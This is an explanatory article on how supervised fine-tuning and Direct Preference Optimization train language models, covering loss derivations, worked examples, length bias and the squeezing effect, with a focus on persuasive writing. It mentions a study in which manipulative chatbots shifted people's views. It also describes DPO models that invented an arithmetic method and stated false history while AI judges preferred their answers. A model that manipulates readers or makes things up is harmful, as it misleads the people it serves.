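# Direct Preference Optimization and supervised fine-tuning for persuasive and coherent text

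## How supervised fine-tuning and DPO train a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) are two ways to further train a language model, a program that has already learned to continue any passage by training on a very large body of text. SFT uses prompts paired with responses worth imitating, while DPO uses prompts with two responses each, one of which somebody judged better. Developers use both methods to turn such a model into a chatbot. Researchers have also tried them on narrower goals, such as writing arguments that convince more readers and long texts that are coherent.

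Comparisons can be expected to help with such goals because few people can write a first-rate speech, but most can say which of two speeches they found more convincing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, notes that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. It is unclear whether comparisons help with persuasion. DPO wins most of the comparisons scored by AI models, but two large experiments on people have produced conflicting results about whether imitation or comparison makes a model more persuasive.

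### What SFT does with probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

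$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where T is the number of tokens and y with the subscript "<t" means all the tokens before the current one. If a response has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its own probability is 0.01.

Products of hundreds of probabilities quickly shrink towards zero, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The natural logarithm of 0.135 is about −2, so a response of 60 tokens, each with that probability, has a log-probability of about −120. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and a drop of 1 means that the text is about 2.7 times less likely.

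SFT takes a response from its dataset and adjusts the model's parameters, for which θ stands, so that the response becomes more probable. The quantity it minimises is the negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For the 60-token response above, this loss is 120. Developers use the same loss in the original training on raw text, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Supervised fine-tuning uses different data, and its sum usually leaves out the prompt tokens so that the model learns to answer questions rather than predict them.

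SFT raises the probability of all the tokens in its training text alike, because the formula has no term for quality. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on forum posts that changed somebody's mind. The posts contain evidence and clear structure, but also typos, sarcasm and perhaps a habit of opening with "Look,". The model learns to imitate all of these features, whether or not they helped to change anyone's mind.

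*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes three problems with using supervised fine-tuning to train a model to write summaries. The loss does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing the less usual of two synonyms. It also rewards the model for putting probability on every human demonstration, including poor ones. Finally, the model always continues human text during training but continues its own text in use, so its errors can accumulate.

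Developers can improve SFT by choosing better examples, and they can use comparisons between responses to choose them. In rejection sampling, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a second model scores them, and SFT continues on only the best ones. However, the model never trains on the bad responses as examples of what to avoid.

### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

DPO trains on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w (the winner) and a rejected response y_l (the loser). Either a person or an AI judge, a language model asked to pick the better text, can make the choice. According to Lambert, most popular DPO datasets now rely on AI judges. The responses may be on-policy, meaning that the model being trained wrote them, or they may come from elsewhere. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, simply took the chosen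 responses from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a very small Qwen model.

To turn verdicts into mathematics, DPO uses a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and that the probability of a verdict depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

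Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO relies on this.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes a single scale of quality for everyone. This is a strong assumption for persuasion, because an appeal that persuades one reader may annoy another. Liu and colleagues observe that ordinary DPO, which makes the same assumption, often skews a model towards the preferences of the majority of its annotators.

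Before DPO, developers used such scores in two stages, under the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first fitted a reward model, a separate network that predicts the score of any response from the collected verdicts. Then they trained the language model to write responses with high scores, subject to a penalty for drifting away from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x, y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

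The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the two models' probability distributions differ. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for a response to the reference model's, averaged over the trained model's own responses. A larger beta makes the penalty stronger.

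A reward model is accurate only for texts like those it was trained on. Without the KL penalty, a language model trained to raise its score will start producing texts for which the scores are meaningless. Stiennon and colleagues give preventing this as one of the penalty's two purposes, the other being to stop the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer.

DPO reaches the same objective without a reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation takes only a few lines. Writing out the KL divergence puts both terms under one average, and dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum:

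$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left( \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x, y) \right)$$

Now define a new distribution, which is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) is the sum of the reweighted terms over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimise can then be written as the KL divergence between π and π*, minus log Z(x). Log Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the solution.

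A smaller beta weakens the penalty for departing from the reference model. Suppose there are only two possible responses, the reference model gives them equal probability, and one has a reward 1 higher than the other. With beta at 1, the best model favours the better response by odds of about 2.7 to 1. With beta at 0.1, the odds rise to about 22,000 to 1.

The solution is of little direct use, because nobody can sum over all possible responses to find Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward instead:

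$$r(x, y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\, \big( \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big)$$

The awkward term, the one with Z(x), depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. In the Bradley–Terry formula only the difference between rewards counts, and the term cancels. What remains is the probability of a verdict in terms of two language models and nothing else. Now put the model in training, π_θ, in the place of π*, and let Δ stand for the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training:

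$$\Delta_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The negative logarithm of the probability of the verdict is then the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big( \beta\, [\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)] \big)$$

In this loss, the first Δ is the change for the chosen text and the second is the change for the rejected text. The loss falls when the first Δ rises relative to the second. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset.

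The derivation is exact, but it assumes a model that can represent any distribution and has reached the optimum of the objective. In practice, training adjusts one network on a limited set of pairs. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the texts in those pairs, whereas the original objective computes a KL penalty on text the model generates. DPO therefore applies that penalty only indirectly, through beta and the reference model.

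The gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, shows the mechanism more plainly. If the implicit reward of a response is

$$\hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta\, \Delta_\theta(y)$$

then for one pair

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x, y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_w)\big)\, \Big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \Big)$$

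Each DPO step raises the probability of the chosen text, with the same update SFT would make, and lowers the probability of the rejected text. A weight between 0 and 1 multiplies both updates. The weight is large when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order and small when they put it in the right order by a wide margin, so the pairs the model still gets wrong affect training most. At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model's text degenerate.

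### One pair, worked through

Take beta at 0.1, the default in the original paper, and a pair in which the reference model happens to favour the wrong text.

| | Reference model | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen text | −120 | −125 | −5 |
| Log-probability of the rejected text | −110 | −135 | −25 |
| Lead of the chosen text | −10 | +10 | +20 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.127 | −0.566 |
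| SFT loss on the chosen text | 120 | 125 | +5 |

Before training, neither text's log-probability has changed, so the expression inside the sigmoid function σ is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After training, the chosen text's log-probability has changed by −5 and the rejected text's by −25. The difference is 20, and multiplying it by a beta of 0.1 gives 2. Since σ(2) is 0.88, the loss is −log 0.88, or 0.127.

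The run went well by DPO's measure. The reference model gave the rejected text about 22,000 times the probability of the chosen text, and training reversed this ratio. But the chosen text also became about 148 times (e to the power 5) less likely, and the ratio reversed only because the probability of the rejected text fell further. By SFT's measure the model got worse, because the loss on the chosen text rose from 120 to 125.

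The DPO loss would also have been 0.127 if the chosen text had risen to −110 and the rejected one had fallen to −120, because the formula uses only the gap, which is 20 in both cases. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the chosen text, which Lambert describes as a frequent result of DPO.

The example also shows how beta affects how far the model moves from its reference. To reduce the loss to 0.127, the gap must widen by 20 at beta 0.1, by 4 at 0.5 (the value Rafailov and colleagues chose for summaries), and by 200 at 0.01. With a large beta, a small move is enough to make the loss low and shrink the weight in the gradient, so the model stays near its reference, while a small beta keeps that weight from shrinking until the model has moved much further.

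The choice of reference model also matters because DPO measures all change relative to it. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that generated the responses in the preference pairs. If no such model exists, they first run SFT on the chosen responses and use the resulting model as the reference, so that it could plausibly produce texts like those in the pairs.

### What "DPO versus SFT" compares

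So DPO normally comes after SFT. Lambert counts about a million SFT examples followed by about a million preference pairs in the recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models from 2024. Nearly all of the leading recipes of 2026 still include an early SFT stage, but they put far more computing power into reinforcement learning, and several end by merging the skills of specialist models into one. Lambert judges DPO to be a little behind reinforcement learning in quality but still widely used because it is much simpler to run.

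*DiaTool-DPO* (2025), a study of models that call on other software during a conversation, trained two models using only a variant of DPO, without supervised fine-tuning. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, got significantly worse on every measure but one, and the smaller one did poorly on all of them. DPO can shift probability from one response to another, but it is poorly suited to teaching a kind of response that the model rarely produces.

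In some exceptions, DPO alone does about as well as SFT. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tested a small model on deciding whether two sentences were paraphrases. SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.05%. These are single runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The task has only two possible answers, so a preference for the right answer over the wrong one carries almost the same information as the right answer. A prompt for persuasive writing, however, has countless possible responses, and knowing that one is better than another provides very little information about what makes writing good.

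A report that "DPO beats SFT" therefore mostly means that SFT plus DPO beat SFT alone. This comparison is legitimate, but it tests only whether a second stage adds anything to the first. The two-stage model has also had more training and usually more data. A stricter test would give the SFT-only model extra SFT on the chosen texts, so that the two models differ only in whether their training used the rejected texts.

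The test also needs the untuned model, to show how much SFT adds before DPO. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for all four versions of a model on a mathematical task. The starting model solved 9.1% of the problems. DPO alone raised this to 18.9%, SFT alone to 34.1%, and SFT followed by DPO to 40.2%. SFT therefore added 25 percentage points, and DPO after it added about six more. "Untuned" is a loose term here, because the starting model's developer had already trained it to follow instructions.

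Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a task closer to essay writing. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, they trained a model to answer questions in keeping with Islamic ethical and legal traditions, using about 2,800 expert-approved responses for SFT and 5,400 preference pairs. Experts then compared answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the SFT model to the baseline in 51.3% of judgments and the baseline in 14.4%. The split was much closer when the SFT model was compared with one that had also trained on the pairs. Experts preferred the model with both stages in 28.0% of judgments and SFT alone in 20.9%, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.166).

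We can't conclude much about persuasion from that result, because the experts were judging faithfulness to a tradition and the preference stage had to improve on a model that SFT had already made much better. But the comparison with the baseline shows that SFT had a large effect, while the effect of the preference pairs is uncertain. Without the baseline, the two methods would have looked nearly tied.

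### Persuasiveness, coherence and fluency

Whether a text counts as more persuasive depends on which of two measures is used. Rated persuasiveness is how convincing a reader or an AI judge says a text is. Attitude change is how far a person's opinion moves after reading the text or having a conversation. The two measures can differ because a reader may find an argument convincing without changing their opinion.

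Human raters score a text, often on a five- or seven-point scale, or pick the more convincing of two. AI judges do the same, following a written instruction. In a common format, the judge sees the texts in shuffled order and writes a short comparison, then a single letter for its choice. Researchers report the win rate, which is the share of comparisons that a model's texts win. AI judges are cheap and quick, but they have known biases. Lambert mentions a preference for long texts and for texts that resemble the judge's own.

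Researchers measure attitude change with opinion surveys. Participants rate their view on a numerical scale, read a text or have a conversation, and then rate it again. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of conversations with manipulative chatbots, participants' views moved by 15.8 points on average. That figure is the absolute change, so it includes movement away from the chatbot's position and the ordinary variation in people's answers when they are asked the same question twice. A good survey therefore has a control group that reads something unrelated, and researchers count only movement in the intended direction beyond what they see in that group.

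*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that studies measure persuasion by attitude change, intentions, compliance or "perceived message effectiveness". It cautioned that the last measure may overestimate success, because people report a larger effect than there is when they are asked to imagine it or want to give the expected answer. The analysis therefore used the outcome from each study that was closest to an actual change in belief or behaviour.

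*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested how well eight AI models could judge whether a reply had changed a person's mind. The test used ChangeMyView, an internet forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. Chen, Chen and Li paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, then had each model play the original poster and say whether each reply had worked. The models were wrong between 41% and 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.079 and 0.178, with GPT-5.5 scoring highest.

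The test was hard because whether a particular stranger is persuaded depends on much that the text does not show, and careful human readers might not have done very well either. The pattern of the models' errors is more worrying than their number. The models agreed with one another much more than any of them agreed with the posters. Both groups favoured long replies with links to evidence. But people responded to new content and confident wording, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post and gave emotional appeals less weight than people did. If DPO trains on such a model's judgments and a similar model then scores the outcome, the win rate can rise because of features that do not persuade human readers.

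Coherence is whether the parts of a text fit together logically and follow a sensible order. Fluency, which some studies call smoothness, is whether the sentences are grammatical and natural. A text can be fluent but incoherent, as in "Taxes fell last year. Penguins cannot fly. The museum therefore opens on Sundays." Both are qualities of the text rather than of the reader's beliefs, so the evidence comes from human ratings and AI judges, not opinion surveys.

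Raters' instructions for judging coherence and fluency vary a good deal. In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), coherence meant that a text keeps to a consistent thread and is not a string of disconnected sentences, while fluency meant grammatical English, with no penalty for simple English. Stiennon and colleagues had raters score coherence out of seven, but defined it as how easy a summary is to read on its own, which would include much of fluency. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) reviewed evaluations of machine translation and found that raters almost never received a proper definition of fluency and had to rely on intuition.

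Automatic scoring has the same weakness, since it can be no clearer than its instructions or training labels. Some metrics learn from texts that people have already labelled, such as the collection described in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), in which annotators sorted English texts into low, medium and high coherence. Others give a language model a list of criteria. In *MENLO* (2025), a project on text quality in 47 languages, the fluency criteria range from grammar and punctuation to "clear structure or logical flow", and a response loses marks when its ideas jump abruptly from one topic to another. A model that learned to order its arguments better would therefore score higher on fluency even if its sentences read no more naturally.

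## Summaries and chat replies in the first DPO paper

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on two open-ended writing tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying to a single message from a user. Neither is a persuasion task, but the experiments included the stricter test of a preference stage, which compares it with extra SFT on the chosen texts alone.

### Two tasks and an AI judge

For summaries, Rafailov and colleagues started with a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, that had already gone through SFT on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. The preference pairs came from Stiennon and colleagues, whose raters had compared summaries by a similar model. Rafailov and colleagues trained the SFT model further with DPO and, separately, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for raising the scores a reward model gives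 to a model's outputs.

GPT-4 then compared each summary with a human-written summary of the same post. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, both at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token. At high temperatures, where the choice of token is more random, PPO's win rate could drop to that of GPT-J without fine-tuning, while DPO's was much steadier.

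The chat experiment used 170,000 conversations from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. Each conversation ends with two replies by a large language model, one of which a person preferred. No SFT model existed for this task, so Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model, on the preferred replies, and then trained it with DPO. GPT-4 compared the new replies with the preferred replies in the dataset. DPO's replies did better than the dataset's, and only one other method came close. That method generates 128 replies to every message and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, which takes far too much computation for ordinary use.

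The dataset's preferred replies were sometimes easy to improve on. When asked what 7 plus 2 is, the preferred reply was "11". The DPO model correctly answered nine, but added a rambling explanation of an "arithmetic-prefix method" that it had made up. GPT-4 judged "11" the better reply and called it accurate.

### The check against human readers

To test whether GPT-4's judgments could replace people's, Rafailov and colleagues asked about two dozen volunteers, mostly Stanford computer science students, to compare summaries. The volunteers preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgments, and the SFT model's to PPO's in 43% of 122. Nobody compared DPO with SFT directly, but applying the Bradley–Terry model to these two figures gives a rough estimate that DPO would win about 65% of the time. With so few judgments, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 74%.

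In comparisons of DPO with PPO, GPT-4 agreed with the volunteers 67% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (65%). However, its judgments depended on the prompt. When told only to choose the summary that better covered the important points, GPT-4 favored long and repetitive summaries more than people did, and DPO won 47% of its comparisons with PPO. Adding concision to the prompt put DPO ahead with 54%, which was closer to the human figure, and Rafailov and colleagues used that version for their main results.

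They also had the models trained on Reddit posts summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. At temperature zero, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries in 36% of cases and PPO's in 26%. At a temperature of 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. DPO kept its lead over PPO on the news articles, but the comparison included no SFT model, so we don't know whether DPO kept its lead over SFT. The fall from 61% on Reddit posts to 36% on news articles doesn't measure how much skill DPO lost, because the reference summaries also changed and may have been harder to beat.

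### What the rejected texts add

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO improves a model simply by showing it more good examples. They gave the same SFT model for summaries further SFT on the chosen summaries from the preference pairs, and it did not improve significantly. DPO used the same chosen summaries and also the rejected ones, so its gain must have come from the contrast between them.

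This is good evidence that a model can learn something from comparisons that it does not learn from imitation, but the setting suits comparisons. Each chosen summary was the better of two by a similar model, so the model in training could already write about as well. It had less to gain from imitating these summaries than from imitating a clearly better writer.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, went further and used chosen texts that were worse than what the model could already write. They took a public dataset of preference pairs, removed every response from models about as good as or better than Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, and trained the larger Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. They measured the result with AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a version of GPT-4. SFT on the chosen responses cut the score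 from 24.9 to 8.9, as one would expect from imitating weaker writers. DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 26.3.

A second experiment by Geng and colleagues shows why this is possible. They counted the bold section headings in a model's answers, which averaged 5.9 before training. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs whose chosen answer had three headings and rejected answer had two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. When they swapped the chosen and rejected answers, the average fell to 1.1. When both answers had three headings, it hardly changed.

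SFT moves a model towards its examples, while DPO moves it in the direction in which the chosen text differs from the rejected text, and may move it far beyond either. This is useful if the difference is better reasoning, but a problem if it is an incidental feature that the raters favoured.

### Longer answers and judges who like them

Length is the obvious candidate for such a feature. In one sample conversation from Rafailov and colleagues, a user asked for help with an essay on the American civil rights movement. The DPO model produced a long, repetitive answer that stopped at the maximum length. It stated that African Americans were the country's dominant ethnic group at the time. The dataset's reply was a short question about what the user wanted to write. GPT-4 chose the DPO answer for its detail.

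Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the effect on the same two datasets, using Pythia-2.8B for both. The raters only slightly preferred longer texts. Preferred chat replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, while preferred summaries averaged 37.9 and rejected ones 35.2. Yet DPO models wrote answers about twice as long on average, far outside the range of the training data, and they wrote more when beta was smaller. In one chat run, the answers had almost doubled in length after a tenth of the first pass through the data, and the win rate peaked at that point.

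DPO's implicit reward helps explain this. It had little or no relation to length on the responses in the dataset, but length accounted for 30% to 46% of its variation on text that the DPO models generated. Much as with the headings, a slight bias in the data had become a strong one on the model's own writing.

Park and colleagues corrected for length by subtracting a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant α times the number of tokens |y|. The derivation of DPO goes through as before, and the loss for one pair gains one term:

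$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big( \beta\, [\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)] + \alpha\, (|y_w| - |y_l|) \big)$$

Suppose α is 0.01 and the chosen text is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. The new term is then 1, which treats length as already explaining part of the preference. At the start of training, this lowers the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen text is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The model therefore learns most from pairs in which the chosen text is shorter.

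The penalty shortened the answers considerably but had little effect on the win rates, which rose slightly for chat and fell slightly for summaries. Neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so a similar win rate with shorter ones suggests that DPO had improved more than length. But each win rate is based on only 256 prompts, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so a modest loss could have gone unnoticed.

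Park and colleagues also report gains of "up to 15-20%" at equal length. These gains are over a more cautious DPO run, with beta at 0.5, whose answers were as short as the penalised model's, not over SFT. They compared DPO with SFT in a small extra experiment, using Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that an AI judge marks out of ten. SFT scored 5.92 with answers of 252 tokens on average, ordinary DPO 6.48 with 276 tokens, and penalised DPO 6.50 with 269. Both DPO models' answers were less than a tenth longer than SFT's, and the penalty did not lower the score.

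The penalty proved hard to set correctly in later work. *BA-DPO* (2026) applied it to MultiPref, another collection of human preferences. The penalty removed between 77% and 89% of the length that DPO had added, but it also gave the model the opposite bias in some pairs, towards the shorter response. Among the models with 8 billion parameters, the AI judge's scores rose with answer length in every case, from 4.9 for the SFT model to 6.7 for the method with the longest answers, so the ranking doesn't show how much of DPO's higher score reflects better writing.

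### Comparisons that control for length

Another approach is to correct the judge's verdicts for length instead of changing the training. AlpacaEval 2 reports a length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two recent base models with SFT and then DPO, and reported both raw and length-controlled win rates.

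| | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 3.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT then DPO | 17.7% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, SFT | 4.8% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, SFT then DPO | 13.1% | 17.2% |

Controlling for length reduces DPO's gain on Llama from 14.0 points to 12.4 and raises it on Qwen from 8.3 to 8.7, so length explains little of DPO's advantage on this benchmark. Some of the remaining gain could come from better examples rather than from the rejected texts. The DPO stage used a different dataset from the one used for SFT, and the comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned only on the chosen responses from that second dataset.

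The size of the gain also depends heavily on beta. The Llama figures in the table are for a beta of 0.01. At 0.1, the default in the original DPO paper, the length-controlled win rate was only 8.7%, and at 0.8 it was 6.6%, no better than SFT. A study that tries only one value of beta can easily find a large benefit or none, depending on the value it uses.

The choice of benchmark and judge can reverse the result. Qu and colleagues took models that another group had released, trained by much the same recipe, and scored them on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The SFT model scored 26.4 and the DPO model 16.3. On a newer version of the benchmark, the scores were 9.2 and 2.3. All eight preference methods they tested did worse than SFT alone. Qu and colleagues warn that these scores may not be comparable with earlier ones, because the original judge is no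 longer available. Still, the same judge scored both models on the same prompts, so DPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 doesn't show that DPO models write better in general.

### DPO with and without an SFT stage

All of these DPO models had gone through SFT first. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) tested how much that matters by running DPO and three related methods on three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, the same model after SFT, and a version that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. Of the 13 benchmarks, only MT-Bench scores written conversation. The others mainly test knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

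On MT-Bench, DPO applied straight to the base model did worse than SFT alone. DPO without SFT also did poorly in *DiaTool-DPO*. Without an SFT stage, two of the related methods did about as well as SFT. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) adds the SFT loss on the chosen response to its preference loss. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single responses marked as good or bad, and its result shows that a method can work without an explicit imitation term.

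On several of the other tests, however, DPO scored higher without SFT. For example, DPO without SFT solved 36.0% of grade-school mathematics problems, while DPO after SFT solved 30.6%. An average over all 13 benchmarks would therefore be a poor guide to whether a chatbot needs an SFT stage to reply well.

When Saeidi and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned model, DPO and further SFT scored almost the same on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, at 7.51 and 7.47. SFT was ahead on the first turn and DPO on the second. Models that had already been through SFT got their best MT-Bench scores with between 1,000 and 10,000 preference pairs, although 63,000 were available.

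## Why DPO can make good text less likely

DPO can lower its loss and still make the chosen text less likely, as the worked pair in the first section showed. When a good text becomes less likely, some other text must become more likely, and a win rate doesn't show which. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) tracked the probabilities of individual texts during training to find out where the lost probability went.

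### Following texts through SFT and DPO

Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned small open models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) on 5,000 examples from Anthropic's chat dataset and, separately, on 5,000 from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-rated responses. For 500 of the training prompts, they regularly measured the log-probability the model assigned to 14 kinds of response. These included the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, chosen responses to other prompts, random English sentences, and the words of the chosen response in random order (one began "me about mentioned can smell, tell happened?").

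The theory behind the experiment concerns a single training step. A step on one text changes parameters that the model uses for every text, so it also changes the probability of texts that are not in the dataset. To a close approximation, the change is

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_{\text{other}}) \approx -\eta\, A\, K\, G$$

where η is the learning rate, the size of the step. G is the push from the loss, which for SFT is the gap between the model's prediction and the training text. K measures how similarly the model treats the two texts, based on how each one's predictions depend on the parameters. A takes account of the fact that probabilities must add up to 1, so that raising one lowers others.

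In SFT, the chosen response's log-probability rose throughout, from about −130 to −90. The log-probabilities of the rejected response and the paraphrases rose a little at first because these texts were similar to the chosen response. They fell later because the gradient from the loss shrank as the model learned the chosen response, and competition for probability then outweighed the effect of similarity. The scrambled texts' log-probabilities fell from the start because these texts had too little in common with normal English to benefit from the training.

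The probability of chosen responses to other prompts also rose, although the model had never seen them paired with the prompt being tested. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is how SFT encourages some kinds of hallucination, in which the model answers one question with material from the answer to another. A model fine-tuned on a collection of arguments could likewise use a statistic from a different debate.

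DPO produced very different curves. The likelihood of the chosen response rose briefly, if at all, and then fell, while that of the rejected response fell faster, so the gap between them kept growing. Paraphrases of the chosen response lost likelihood faster than the response itself, but more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected one. The model was therefore learning the comparison and applying it to similar texts, but almost every text in the collection was becoming less likely, including the good responses.

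The probability had gone to the model's most likely tokens. At each position in the chosen response, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token given the preceding words. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data, faster than the chosen response's log-probability had risen under SFT.

### The squeezing effect in a vocabulary of four words

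Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and they derive it for a simplified model that predicts one token from fixed features. A language model first gives each token a score, called a logit. It then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. If training pushes down the log-probability of a rejected token l, with a step of size s, the logits change as follows:

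$$z_l' = z_l - s\,(1 - p_l), \qquad z_i' = z_i + s\,p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

The rejected token's logit falls, and every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own current probability. Suppose an essay has reached the words "This policy would", and the model can continue in only four ways. The table shows the effect of one deliberately large step, with s equal to 1.

| Next word | Before | After pushing down "ameliorate" | After pushing down "help" |
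|---|---|---|---|
| help | 70.0% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| protect | 20.0% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| strengthen | 9.0% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| ameliorate | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

When "ameliorate" is the rejected word, it can lose only one percentage point of probability, yet "help" gains more than ten. Nearly all of that gain comes from "protect" and "strengthen", neither of which was rejected. Their logits rise by 0.20 and 0.09, but the logit of "help" rises by 0.70, so their share of the probability falls. When "help" is the rejected word, all three alternatives gain probability.

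Training against an unlikely rejected text therefore does more unintended harm to other text than training against a likely one. The push on a rejected token also doesn't fade as its probability p falls, because 1 − p in the formula is close to its maximum when p is close to zero. SFT avoids this problem because its push on a token vanishes as the token's probability approaches 1. DPO's weight on a pair eventually shrinks, but at the start of training it is the same however unlikely the rejected text is. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which analyses models that take images as well as text, likewise attributes the problem to rejected responses that are too easy to tell apart from good ones.

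A more concentrated distribution can cause repetition. Suppose a model has just written a ten-word sentence, and the most likely next word at each step is the one that would repeat it. If each of those words has a probability of 0.8, the model repeats the whole sentence 11% of the time. At 0.97, it does so 74% of the time. Ren and Sutherland found responses that kept repeating in this way after DPO. They suggest squeezing as a possible cause, and their probability measurements are consistent with it, but they did not report how often the repetition occurred. The trained debaters discussed later also repeated themselves.

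They also varied how long SFT lasted before DPO, and found that probabilities fell faster during DPO after ten passes of SFT than after one. Long SFT on the chosen responses makes the distribution more peaked and the rejected responses less likely, and both changes strengthen the squeeze. Developers who run SFT longer to get a better starting point may therefore make DPO more destructive.

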